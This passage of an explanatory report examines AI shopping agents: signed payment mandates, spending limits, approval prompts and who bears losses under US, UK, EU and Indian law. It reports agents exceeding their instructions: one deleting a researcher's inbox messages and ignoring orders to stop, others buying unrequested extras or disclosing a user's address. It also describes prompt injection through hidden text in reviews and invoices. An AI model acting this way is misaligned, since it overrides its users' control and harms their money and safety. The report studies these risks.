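| Who checks | Credential provider and network check the payment; shop checks the goods | The token's issuer applies its limits | Network checks the payment; merchant checks the goods |
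| What the issuer can learn about the instruction | Payment conditions, if it receives the mandate | Nothing from the token | The minimum it needs, such as for fraud checks |
| What happens at $162 | The credential provider refuses to release a token | The charge fails only if the platform set a lower maximum | The amount check fails |

A single purchase may involve more than one of these designs. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, presents Verifiable Intent as an extra layer that can work with either ACP or AP2.

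These designs are still changing. In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance as starting points for a shared standard. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (2026), a working group will evaluate both and develop them further. That September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry had not yet settled who is behind an agent's transaction or how anyone would confirm it. Google's public code samples for AP2 use imitation payment companies, so they can show that the messages fit together but not how often mandates would catch mistakes in real shopping.

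Shops also have to take part. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format in which agents and shops exchange carts and orders, includes AP2 as an optional extension. In the August 2026 version, the extension becomes active only if both sides support it. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) then requires the shop to sign its prices and items and the agent's platform to supply signed mandates. An agent that fills in a shop's web forms gets no signed cart, and most of the agent orders Forter detected in late November were placed that way.

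Issuers have less direct access to the user's instruction than shops do. EMVCo's draft framework proposes "Intent Services" that would let companies involved in a card payment register what the shopper authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

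### A purchase that passes and is still wrong

Suppose one of the three models on Monday's list is a road shoe that the agent mistook for a trail shoe because its name includes "Ridge". The shopper skimmed the list and approved it with a fingerprint. On Thursday, the price drops to $140 and the agent buys a pair.

Every AP2 check passes. The product code is on the list, the quantity is one, the shop is an allowed merchant, 14000 is less than 14999, Thursday is before Friday, and all the signatures are valid. But the shopper gets smooth-soled shoes that slide on wet mud.

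A signature can prove that someone approved certain terms and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the terms captured what the shopper meant. The agent made its mistake while drafting the list, before there was anything to sign, so the later checks compared the purchase with a mistaken list.

Google's documentation presents signed mandates as an answer to agents that misinterpret requests, under the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The claim holds for mistakes the agent makes after the shopper signs, such as the attempt to spend $162. But before that, the agent still has to infer which products count as trail shoes, and its guess becomes part of the agreed terms when the shopper approves it.

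The other designs don't close this gap either. Verifiable Intent checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but it treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as "informational context". If the description included "trail", a person could read it afterwards, but the software wouldn't compare it with the shoe. An ACP token has no field for the product. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, introduced Verifiable Intent in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) by asking how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked". The record can show only whether the agent stayed within the conditions that the software can test.

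Terms can also go out of date. If the shopper buys a pair in a store on Wednesday and forgets to cancel the mandate, the agent can still buy another on Thursday. Verifiable Intent's conditions cover only the purchase and the payment, so a proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would add conditions about the state of the world when the agent acts. Such a condition would help only if someone had thought of it in advance and the software could test it reliably.

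Misleading text that an agent reads while shopping can also influence its choice. AP2's designers assume that no agent is fully trustworthy and rely on the mandate to limit the damage. Here, the shopper could lose at most $149.99 on one purchase, and only at one of two shops they had approved. The mandate protects the shopper's money, but it doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right shoes.

### Clearer terms and a second look

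Better drafting would prevent some of these mistakes. AP2 already requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the shopper wants before it shops alone. The shopper would be much more likely to spot the error on a screen that showed "Ridge 4, road shoe, smooth sole" than on one that showed a product code and a name. The agent could also ask whether "by Friday" refers to payment or delivery.

Developers could also add a condition for the type of shoe, which the shop's software would compare with a label in its catalogue. This would catch the road shoe if the shop had labelled it correctly. However, shops would have to agree on the categories and on where to put a shoe sold for both roads and trails. Each shop would also label its own goods, so it would have a reason to mislabel them to make a sale. Adding conditions also makes the mandate longer, and a shopper who skims a list of three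 shoes is unlikely to read twenty conditions carefully.

Another remedy is to ask the shopper again when a purchase looks unusual. AP2 lets a merchant ask the shopper to return if the merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, for instance because the mandate doesn't name a specific product. A wallet or agent provider could do the same for an unfamiliar shop or an item unlike anything the shopper has bought before. The road shoe might not trigger such a rule, since it is an ordinary product at an ordinary price from an approved shop.

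Each confirmation reduces the convenience that made the agent attractive. An agent might make 100 purchases a year and get four wrong. If its provider asked the shopper to confirm the 20 most unusual purchases, and these included three of the four mistakes, the shopper would face 17 unnecessary interruptions to catch three errors. Confirming all 100 would give the shopper a chance to catch the fourth, but many people would probably start approving without looking. Some requests would also come at bad times. If the price drops at 3 a.m., the shoes may have sold out by the time the shopper wakes up.

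For now, many people may not mind the interruptions. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. The mandate adds less for shoppers who want to approve every final cart anyway, and according to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job in that case.

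## How much harm can spending limits prevent?

When the agent chose the wrong running shoes, the mandate capped the shopper's loss at $149.99. But an agent that shops every day can make many such mistakes. The possible loss then depends on several limits together and on how soon someone notices the problem.

### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Who can enforce it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
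| Amount per payment | $50 | Issuer, network or agent provider | Any number of $50 payments |
| Total budget | $1,500 | Issuer, for its own accounts; agent provider, for payments through its platform | A single bad purchase of $1,500 |
| Number of payments | 10 a day | Issuer, network or agent provider | Ten expensive mistakes a day |
| Merchant category | Sports shops | Issuer or network, using the code the acquirer gives the shop | Anything a sports shop sells |
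| Named merchants | Two shops | Issuer or network, often through a token | The wrong item from either shop |
| Time window | Until Friday | Issuer or network, often through a token | Any mistake before Friday |
| Approval above a threshold | Ask above $100 | Whoever releases the payment | Every payment up to $100, and any the user approves by mistake |

The party that sets a spending limit often isn't the one that enforces it. A user might set a $50 limit in a banking app, which the card issuer enforces by declining anything larger. If the user only types "don't spend more than $50" into a chat with the agent, the limit depends on the model following it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's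 inbox and didn't stop when told to.

An agent provider can do better by enforcing the limit in ordinary code that the model can't change. Such a limit can cover every card the user has connected to the platform, but not purchases through another company's agent. Someone who runs a free model at home has no provider to enforce a limit.

The issuer's limits apply to the account, whichever agent is using it. Networks can add limits to tokens or apply an issuer's rules on its behalf. In April 2026, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a service then in pilot that offers businesses "spend controls" for agent payments on Visa and other cards. The announcement doesn't specify which kinds of limit these include.

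The law can require banks to offer spending limits, as a new EU regulation will. It can also set an amount above which the payer must authenticate again, as India does for recurring payments.

### The most an agent can spend

Suppose a user gives an agent a card with three limits: c = $50 per payment, n = 10 payments a day and B = $1,500 in total. The agent starts buying things the user doesn't want, as fast as the limits allow, and D days pass before someone notices and blocks the card.

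The agent can spend at most c × n = $500 a day, or c × n × D over the whole period. It also can't spend more than B. The loss, before any refunds, is therefore at most the smaller of the two:

**loss ≤ min(B, c × n × D)**

If someone notices after one day, the user can lose at most $500. The maximum loss grows by $500 a day until it reaches the $1,500 budget after three days, and further delay doesn't increase it.

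The cap per payment prevents little harm by itself. With no limit on the number of payments or the total spent, an agent making one $50 payment a minute could spend $72,000 in a day, if the account had that much money or credit. With the daily limits but no total budget, a user who looked only at a monthly statement could lose $15,000 in 30 days.

How the bank counts also matters. If the daily count resets at midnight, the agent can make ten payments just before midnight and ten just after, and spend $1,000 in an hour. D must then include every calendar date on which the agent was active, even for a few minutes. Similarly, if a budget renews each month, the agent could spend $1,500 in the last three days of March and another $1,500 in the first three days of April.

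### Several accounts or several agents

The bound applies to one set of limits. If the agent can use three cards, each with the limits above and no shared total, it can spend up to $1,500 in one day and $4,500 in four days.

The same happens if one user has three agents, each with its own token and its own $1,500 budget. Even if the tokens all draw on a single card, the agents can spend a total of $4,500 unless the issuer also limits the card. Agents can also cause trouble without malfunctioning. If the user asks two of them to find running shoes, both may buy a pair, and neither purchase will exceed a limit.

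If one card is declined, the agent may also try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, raises the same problem about agents' access to computers. It asks what "deny" means "when an agent can find another way".

A shared limit requires someone who can add up all the payments. An issuer can do this for the accounts it holds, and an agent provider can do it for the cards on its platform. If the payments are spread across two banks and two agent providers, they would have to exchange information. A simpler option is to put $1,500 in a separate account and let the agents draw only on that account. With overdrafts and automatic top-ups switched off, the balance acts as the shared limit.

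### When a control fails

The calculation assumes that the controls work, but Visa's terms for its business payment controls, dated 6 February 2026, limit when they do (Visa, 2026). The controls apply only to Visa card payments that pass through Visa's own processing system. Visa also warns that they won't work correctly if required data in the payment message are missing, inconsistent or inaccurate. For example, if a shop's acquirer has given it the wrong category code, a control meant to block that type of shop may let the payment through.

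Visa provides the product "as is" and, as far as the law allows, disclaims liability for "any failure of authorization controls to block or allow a card transaction". A company that set a $50 cap and was then charged $900 could not expect Visa to pay the $850 difference. The product also has an optional generative AI service that recommends controls, and the terms make the customer responsible for checking them.

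Disclaimers like this are common in software contracts and don't show that the controls often fail. These terms cover a business product, so a consumer's bank might still owe a refund under its own contract or the law. But a company that relies on the controls should treat $1,500 as the most it will lose if they work, and check its actual spending against that figure.

### Spending limits in EU law

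The EU is about to make some limits a legal right. Negotiators have agreed on a regulation requiring banks and other payment providers to offer spending limits and blocking measures, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Member state governments approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so the right probably won't take effect before late 2028.

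Article 51 of the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) contains the main rules:

- The customer can choose a maximum for each payment or for a set period, and can choose different limits for different means of payment.
- The provider can't change these limits on its own.
- If a payment would exceed the limit, the provider must refuse it and tell the customer why.
- If the customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours. The customer can shorten or switch off this delay, but that change must itself wait until the existing delay has passed.
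- The provider must notify the customer immediately when someone asks to change a limit.

The delay could be useful against an agent that can operate its user's banking app. Suppose a fake shop persuades the agent at 3 a.m. to raise the limit from €50 to €500. The bank sends a notification at once, but the higher limit doesn't apply until 7 a.m. A user who wakes at 6:30 and reads the message has time to reverse the change. A user who has switched off the delay, or who lets the agent manage their notifications, loses this protection.

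Providers may also block a card or other payment instrument if they suspect fraud or unauthorised use, and must review the reasons for a block within two business days. A separate article requires them to let customers report theft or unauthorised use free of charge at any time, and to stop all use of the instrument after a report. Reporting shortens D, the time the agent can keep spending, but only once the user knows there is a problem.

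The regulation requires providers to offer limits, but customers don't have to set any. Article 51 covers amounts but gives customers no right to restrict which shops an agent uses or how many payments it makes. It doesn't mention agents, so whether a customer can set a separate limit for one may depend on whether the agent's token counts as a separate payment instrument.

### India's rules for recurring payments

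India already has detailed rules for e-mandates, which are standing permissions for recurring payments, such as subscriptions, that happen without the customer present. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) sets out these rules, which took effect on 21 April and cover cards, prepaid accounts and UPI, the country's instant payment system.

The customer must pass an extra authentication check to register an e-mandate and another for the first payment, unless the two happen together. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 (roughly $160) need no extra check. For insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, the threshold is ₹100,000. Every e-mandate has a validity period, and if the amount can vary, the issuer must let the customer set a maximum for each payment.

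The issuer must also notify the customer of the merchant, amount and time at least 24 hours before most payments. The customer can then cancel that payment or the whole e-mandate. A customer who reads the notice can therefore stop a bad payment before D in the loss bound begins. The 24-hour wait suits a monthly subscription, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that waits for a price to drop and must then buy quickly.

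Customers may not expect the framework's rule that payments under an e-mandate "shall not be subject to any other limits / controls set by the customer". Suppose a customer limits their card to ₹10,000 a month and has four e-mandates, each with a maximum of ₹5,000. If each merchant charges the maximum once in a month, the customer pays ₹20,000, and the card limit blocks none of the payments. The rule presumably prevents a forgotten card limit from cutting off someone's insurance, but it also means that no single limit covers all of a customer's e-mandates. One clause is headed "Transaction limits and velocity check", but it sets no maximum number of payments.

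### What an amount can't show

Spending limits don't distinguish purchases the user wanted from those the user didn't. In Yan's experiment, a simulated agent went beyond its task by adding $12 of travel insurance to a trip and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. A $50 cap would have allowed both purchases.

Spending limits also allow unwise or illegal purchases that fall within them. An agent that spends $45 on a jacket the day before a sale has stayed within its budget. A $40 box of fireworks may be legal in one state and illegal in the next, but a $50 cap would allow it in both. Blocking a whole category of shops would prevent some illegal purchases, but also many legal ones.

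The harm can also be far greater than the price. If an agent orders $20 of medicine that reacts badly with something the user already takes, the financial loss is at most $20, but the user could become seriously ill. Some harm involves no spending. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, cites a report that Meta's Muse gave out its user's home address without permission, and a buyer went to the house as a result. The user was apparently selling something, so a spending limit would not have prevented this.

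### Asking the user first

A user can try to catch such purchases by requiring approval for any purchase above a low amount. This works only if the user reads the requests and judges them well.

Several studies of computer agents suggest that many people don't review approval prompts carefully. Of the 16 agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

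Yan's experiment offers better evidence about everyday purchases. Yan published the main analysis plan before collecting the data, and the 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model passed to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending and three other types of action.

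| Unrequested purchase | Asked about every action | Asked after AI screening | Asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 approved (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 approved (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

In the group with standing rules, 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending, so they still had to decide on each purchase. People in this group saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. If fatigue were the main problem, fewer prompts should have led to better decisions. The results suggest that people also approve unrequested actions because the actions look useful or harmless.

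The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so assignment wasn't fully random. People in that group also saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Nobody was spending their own money, and participants typically finished in about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how they would respond after a thousand prompts.

Even so, the figures help show how much protection approval adds. Suppose an agent attempts ten unwanted $50 purchases in a day. With no approval step, the user loses $500. If the user approves purchases at the first group's rate of about a third, the expected loss is roughly $170. At the third group's rate, it is about $305. Approval reduces the expected loss, but unlike a cap, it doesn't lower the maximum, because the user might approve all ten.

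The content of the approval prompt also seems to matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused an office agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55% of the harmful actions with a conventional prompt, but 24% when the prompt repeated the user's original instruction and explained what the action would do in light of the agent's earlier steps. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, 86% instead of 92%. When a plain log of the same facts replaced the explanation, they approved 33% of the harmful actions, so most of the benefit probably came from giving people more information.

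Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the explanation and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. With the explanation, a user whose agent makes ten purchases a day would spend more than five minutes checking them, and many users would soon skip this. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests reserving stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, a shopper could set a $50 cap for returnable goods and require approval for every non-refundable ticket, whatever its price.

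## What does the law say when an agent exceeds its instructions?

Some unwanted purchases will get past every limit and approval prompt, and many users will then ask their bank for the money back. Whether the bank has to refund them usually depends on authorisation in the legal sense of the payer's consent. The law treats these three cases differently:

- Theft: a criminal breaks into the agent provider's computers, copies the shopper's card details and spends $500.
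- Broken limit: the shopper tells the agent to spend less than $150 on trail shoes, and it pays $162.
- Poor choice: the agent obeys every limit but pays $140 for road shoes, which the shopper doesn't want.

| What the shopper is likely to lose | US debit card | US credit card | UK or EU bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | At most $50, if the shopper reports it promptly | Nothing, for an online purchase | Usually at most £35 or €50 |
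| Broken limit | Probably the full $162 | Probably the full $162 | Depends on what the shopper consented to |
| Poor choice | $140, unless the shop accepts a return | $140, unless the shopper wins a dispute over the goods | Often little, because the shopper can usually return the shoes |

These are the legal minimums, and card networks often promise more.

### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

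Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and the consumer received no benefit.

The theft meets this definition. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, gives a very similar example, in which a criminal hacks a company's computers and steals account details that a consumer had shared with it. A consumer who reports a theft within two days of discovering it is liable for at most $50. After that the maximum rises to $500, and a consumer who waits more than 60 days can lose more, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks.

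A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. The limits also protect someone who gives their card details to a fake shopping agent, because the CFPB doesn't count sharing details with a fraudster as granting access.

The regulation treats a genuine agent that breaks a limit differently. Its definition of unauthorised transfers excludes those made by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of getting into the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, applies the exclusion to people who exceed their authority. If a consumer lets a relative or co-worker use a card and that person overspends, the consumer is "fully liable for the transfers" until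 they notify the bank.

If the same rule covers agents, the shopper is liable for the whole $162, not just the extra $12. A shopper who loses $500 to a thief and reports it the next day owes at most $50, but one whose agent overspends by $500 would owe all of it. Calling the bank would end the shopper's liability only for later payments. The commentary leaves open whether a shopper could notify the bank in advance that the agent's authority ends at $150.

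The shopper has an even weaker case for a refund on the road shoes, having approved them. Regulation E gives consumers no general right to reject goods. It does count an "incorrect" transfer as an error, but the bank sent the shop exactly the $140 that the agent ordered.

### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z protects credit card holders from unauthorised use. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines this as use by a person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. State law determines whether someone had authority, but broadly the three kinds are:

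- actual authority, which the cardholder has given, such as permission to buy shoes;
- implied authority, which reasonably goes with the task, such as permission to pay for delivery;
- apparent authority, which others can reasonably infer from what the cardholder has done.

A cardholder normally owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. In the theft case, the shopper owes nothing, because an issuer can't charge even the $50 when someone without authority orders online using only the number and other details printed on the card.

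Apparent authority makes a purchase over the limit harder to dispute, because the shop sees an agent with a working card and has no reason to suspect a $150 limit. The official commentary also applies the same rule to credit cards as to debit cards. A cardholder who gives someone a card is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

A signed mandate might help the shopper, because a shop that has received a list of approved products can't easily claim it believed the agent could buy something else. But in the Agent Payments Protocol, the price limit goes to the shopper's digital wallet rather than to the shop. A state court would have to decide whether a limit the shop couldn't see affected the agent's apparent authority.

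The two regulations may also differ when a criminal manipulates a genuine agent, for example with hidden text in a fake review. Regulation E's commentary protects consumers when a person "obtained the access device" through fraud or robbery, but this criminal never had the card. Regulation Z's commentary also protects consumers when a person "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A shopper could argue that the criminal initiated the purchase through the agent, so a credit card may offer better protection against this attack.

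A credit card also gives the shopper two ways to challenge the charge for the road shoes. The first is the procedure for billing errors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) defines these errors to include charges for goods "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee", or not delivered as agreed. The CFPB explains that the shopper doesn't have to contact the shop first.

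Here, though, the shop kept to the agreement by delivering the exact model the agent ordered. The shopper might refuse the parcel and argue that nobody accepted the shoes. The shop could reply that the agent accepted them at checkout as the shopper's "designee", but that argument looks weak because sales law usually lets buyers inspect goods before accepting them. Even so, a shopper who refuses goods that match the order may be breaking the contract.

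In its briefing *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin expects some people to dispute agent purchases they merely regret, which it calls "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". It warns that merchants will bear the loss in practice when such disputes succeed, and that a merchant with too many disputes could lose its ability to take cards.

The second way is to complain to the card issuer about the shop and withhold payment. The purchase must exceed $50, the shopper must first try to resolve the dispute with the shop, and the transaction must normally take place in the shopper's state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. However, the complaint must be one that would succeed against the shop, and this shop sold what the agent asked for.

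### Business payments in the United States

Businesses have weaker protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or digital signature that must accompany each order. Under section 4A-202, an order generally binds the customer "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith.

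Suppose a company lets an agent wire up to $5,000 to suppliers, and the agent sends $9,000 with a valid signature. If the company set the limit only in the agent's software, the company bears the loss. But section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires the bank to comply with written instructions that restrict which orders it may accept. A company that had told its bank in writing to reject orders above $5,000 would have a much stronger claim, provided the instruction arrived in time and didn't conflict with the company's agreement with the bank.

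A thief's payment order can bind the company too. Under section 4A-203, the company can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't gain access through its payment staff, its systems or a source it controlled. If the thief stole the signing key from the agent provider, the parties might have to argue over whether the company controlled that provider.

### Consent in the United Kingdom and the European Union

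The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have no equivalent of the American exclusion for people the consumer gave access to. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, in a form agreed with the bank.

The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to cover up to £35 of the loss after a theft, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their card or security details. A bank's record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer consented.

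When an agent breaks a spending limit, the outcome therefore depends on what the shopper consented to and how. If the shopper approved a £150 limit through a process the bank recognises, a £162 payment arguably falls outside that consent. If the shopper only typed the limit into a chat with the agent, the bank can say it received a properly authenticated payment and knew of no limit. It might also argue that giving the agent the card details broke the account's terms.

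RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, gives a harder example. A small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The business consented to the agent paying invoices, but it is unclear whether it consented to this payment. RUSI suggests that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose recipients, and finds the rules unclear about which one a customer gives when setting up an agent. The UK has a separate refund scheme for people tricked into sending money, but it is uncertain whether the scheme applies when the fraudster tricks their software instead.

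The Treasury published the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) on 14 July. Question 15 asks how the law should adapt to payments by agents, including whether the rules on "authentication and consent" and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation says the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may be unable to "fully facilitate" its use. It doesn't propose an answer on liability.

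In October, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November, it asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent and what liabilities this could create, as Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). It also warned technology companies that their agents may be providing payment services that require its permission. None of this changes who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

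The EU's current law has the same consent test, because the UK regulations put an EU directive into British law. The payer's loss after a theft is usually capped at €50. The new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of that directive, still awaits its final vote and probably won't apply before late 2028. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on a Digital Fairness Act mainly covered manipulative website design and other unfair treatment of online shoppers, not when a bank must refund a payment.

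For the road shoes, a much older rule is more useful. UK and EU consumers who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the agent misunderstood the shopper. The shopper may have to pay for return postage. The right doesn't cover some purchases, such as custom-made goods and hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

### Can software be a "person"?

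The American rules on exceeding authority refer to a person who receives access. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines "person" as a human being or an organisation, such as a corporation. Because software is neither, a shopper could argue that no person received the debit card and that the exclusion doesn't apply.

However, Regulation E's basic definition of an unauthorised transfer requires that "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, a bank can reply that the shopper made the payment using software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, supports this view by calling computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Arguing that an agent isn't a person may therefore avoid the exclusion but also leave the shopper without the regulation's protection.

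The bank could also identify the agent provider as the person. The provider is usually a corporation, and the shopper gave it access to the card, so the commentary on exceeding authority would apply directly.

The shopper's best answer may be that the provider initiated the payment but never received an access device. The definition of an access device covers means of access "that may be used by the consumer", and a token that works only for the agent arguably isn't one. But the shopper would still have to show that the provider lacked actual authority to make the payment. A shopper who kept the $162 shoes would also find it hard to argue that they received no benefit.

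Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour, whether the user gave the credentials to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association treats it as an open question whether a user who connects an agent has provided an access device. It notes that the law puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank, but still calls the exclusion a "trap" that could leave consumers with the full loss.

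### Is this fair to consumers?

The commentary's examples are a relative and a co-worker. A consumer knows these people, can judge whether to trust them and can ask them for the money back. An agent's user can't inspect the model and has no practical way to correct it. The agent provider can fix a fault for all its users at once and spread the cost of occasional mistakes across them.

Banks also have a reasonable objection to paying. They usually can't see the user's instruction, and they don't control the agent. If they had to refund every purchase that exceeded a user's limit, some users would falsely claim to have set a lower limit. Signed mandates would make such claims easier to check, but banks might still prefer to block agents. Goodwin points out that banks can reduce their risk by restricting the use of their cards with agents.

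These arguments favour placing the loss on the provider, which received the instruction and built the product. A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Regulators may still find it easier to act against banks. An article from EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce in New York, describes banks and card issuers as the firms the state's financial regulator can reach.

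### Private rules or a new statute

A paper from the Consumer Bankers Association recognises the gap but argues that new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private rules for everyone involved, including AI developers, merchants and banks. The paper follows a two-day meeting the association held in autumn 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer groups.

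Its main evidence is the history of payment cards. The networks chose to give cardholders more protection than the law required so that people would feel safe using them. An industry body could also change its standards faster than Congress can change a statute, and could keep agents that don't comply off the major networks. Some people at the meeting feared that official answers given now would become permanent and discourage better products.

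That history only partly supports the proposal. According to the association, Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were new, and its clear limits on liability gave people the confidence to use them. The networks then added protections beyond that legal minimum. The law may set no minimum for purchases in which an agent breaks its user's limit. The association's members would also pay much of the cost if Congress extended refunds to these purchases.

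The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the meeting, but its ground rules prevented the paper from attributing comments to anyone. The doubts it records are close to what a consumer advocate would say:

- If serious harm comes before new law, consumers could have "little recourse".
- A body that writes industry standards may favour the companies that run it.
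- Few people read terms of service, and almost nobody can negotiate them.
- Agents may move payments to newer systems, such as stablecoins, that offer fewer protections.

Some attendees wanted legislation that would place a duty on whoever builds an agent, although the paper calls those who favoured legislation a "distinct minority". The National Consumer Law Center has long asked Congress to close a similar gap by extending the 1978 act to payments that scammers trick consumers into making.

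Private rules and statutes can work together, but only statutes can set a minimum that companies can't remove. The CFPB says a bank can't use less generous network rules or contract terms to reduce a consumer's rights under Regulation E. But a network can withdraw a right that exists only in its own rules.

### Claims against the agent provider

If the bank owes nothing, the shopper can still bring a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unresolved dispute, because the payment statutes don't settle it. Courts would have to apply contract and agency law and decide each case on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

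The claim over the broken limit is the simpler one. If the provider let the shopper set a maximum price of $150 and the agent paid $162, the provider failed to do what it had promised. Its terms of service might limit what it owes, but the facts would be clear.

The road shoes are a harder case, because the shopper approved a list that included them. Goodwin gives a similar example. An agent books a flight that meets all of the user's stated conditions but has a one-hour connection, in which the passenger must clear customs and check in their bags again. The user could argue that a connection a person could actually make was an obvious condition, even though they never stated it. The provider could reply that no list of instructions can cover everything, so the user accepted some risk of a poor choice.

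Agency law could give the user more protection than the contract does. A human agent must act loyally and stay within the authority the user gave. Suppose the shopping agent paid $149 at a shop that gives the agent's provider a commission, when another shop had the same pair for $120. The purchase is within the limit, but a human agent would normally have to disclose the commission and get the shopper's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association finds it unclear whether AI tools legally count as agents. If they don't, their providers might not owe users these duties.

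The provider may also have duties under Regulation E. A company that isn't a bank counts as a "financial institution" if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a mobile wallet that makes payments from a consumer's debit card. An agent provider with a similar wallet might have to investigate errors. The shopper would have a better argument against the provider than against the bank that the $162 payment was "incorrect", because the provider knew about the $150 limit and the bank didn't.

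Other claims are less promising. Product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and American courts often reject claims for purely financial losses. Government agencies can act against a provider that deceives its users, but this doesn't guarantee any individual shopper a refund.

For small losses, the cost of making a claim may matter more than the law. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $162. Users with the same complaint could share the cost in a class action, but many online services have arbitration clauses that prevent this. People at the association's meeting therefore doubted that consumers would bring many small claims against agent providers. Someone who builds their own agent from a free model may have no provider to claim against.

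## What do card network rules say about who pays?

Card networks often promise shoppers more protection than the law requires. Their rules also determine which company bears a loss when the shopper doesn't, and a network can enforce those rules without a court by moving money between banks. A shopper trying to recover $162 may therefore do better under a network's rules than by suing the agent provider.

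### The ordinary rules for online payments

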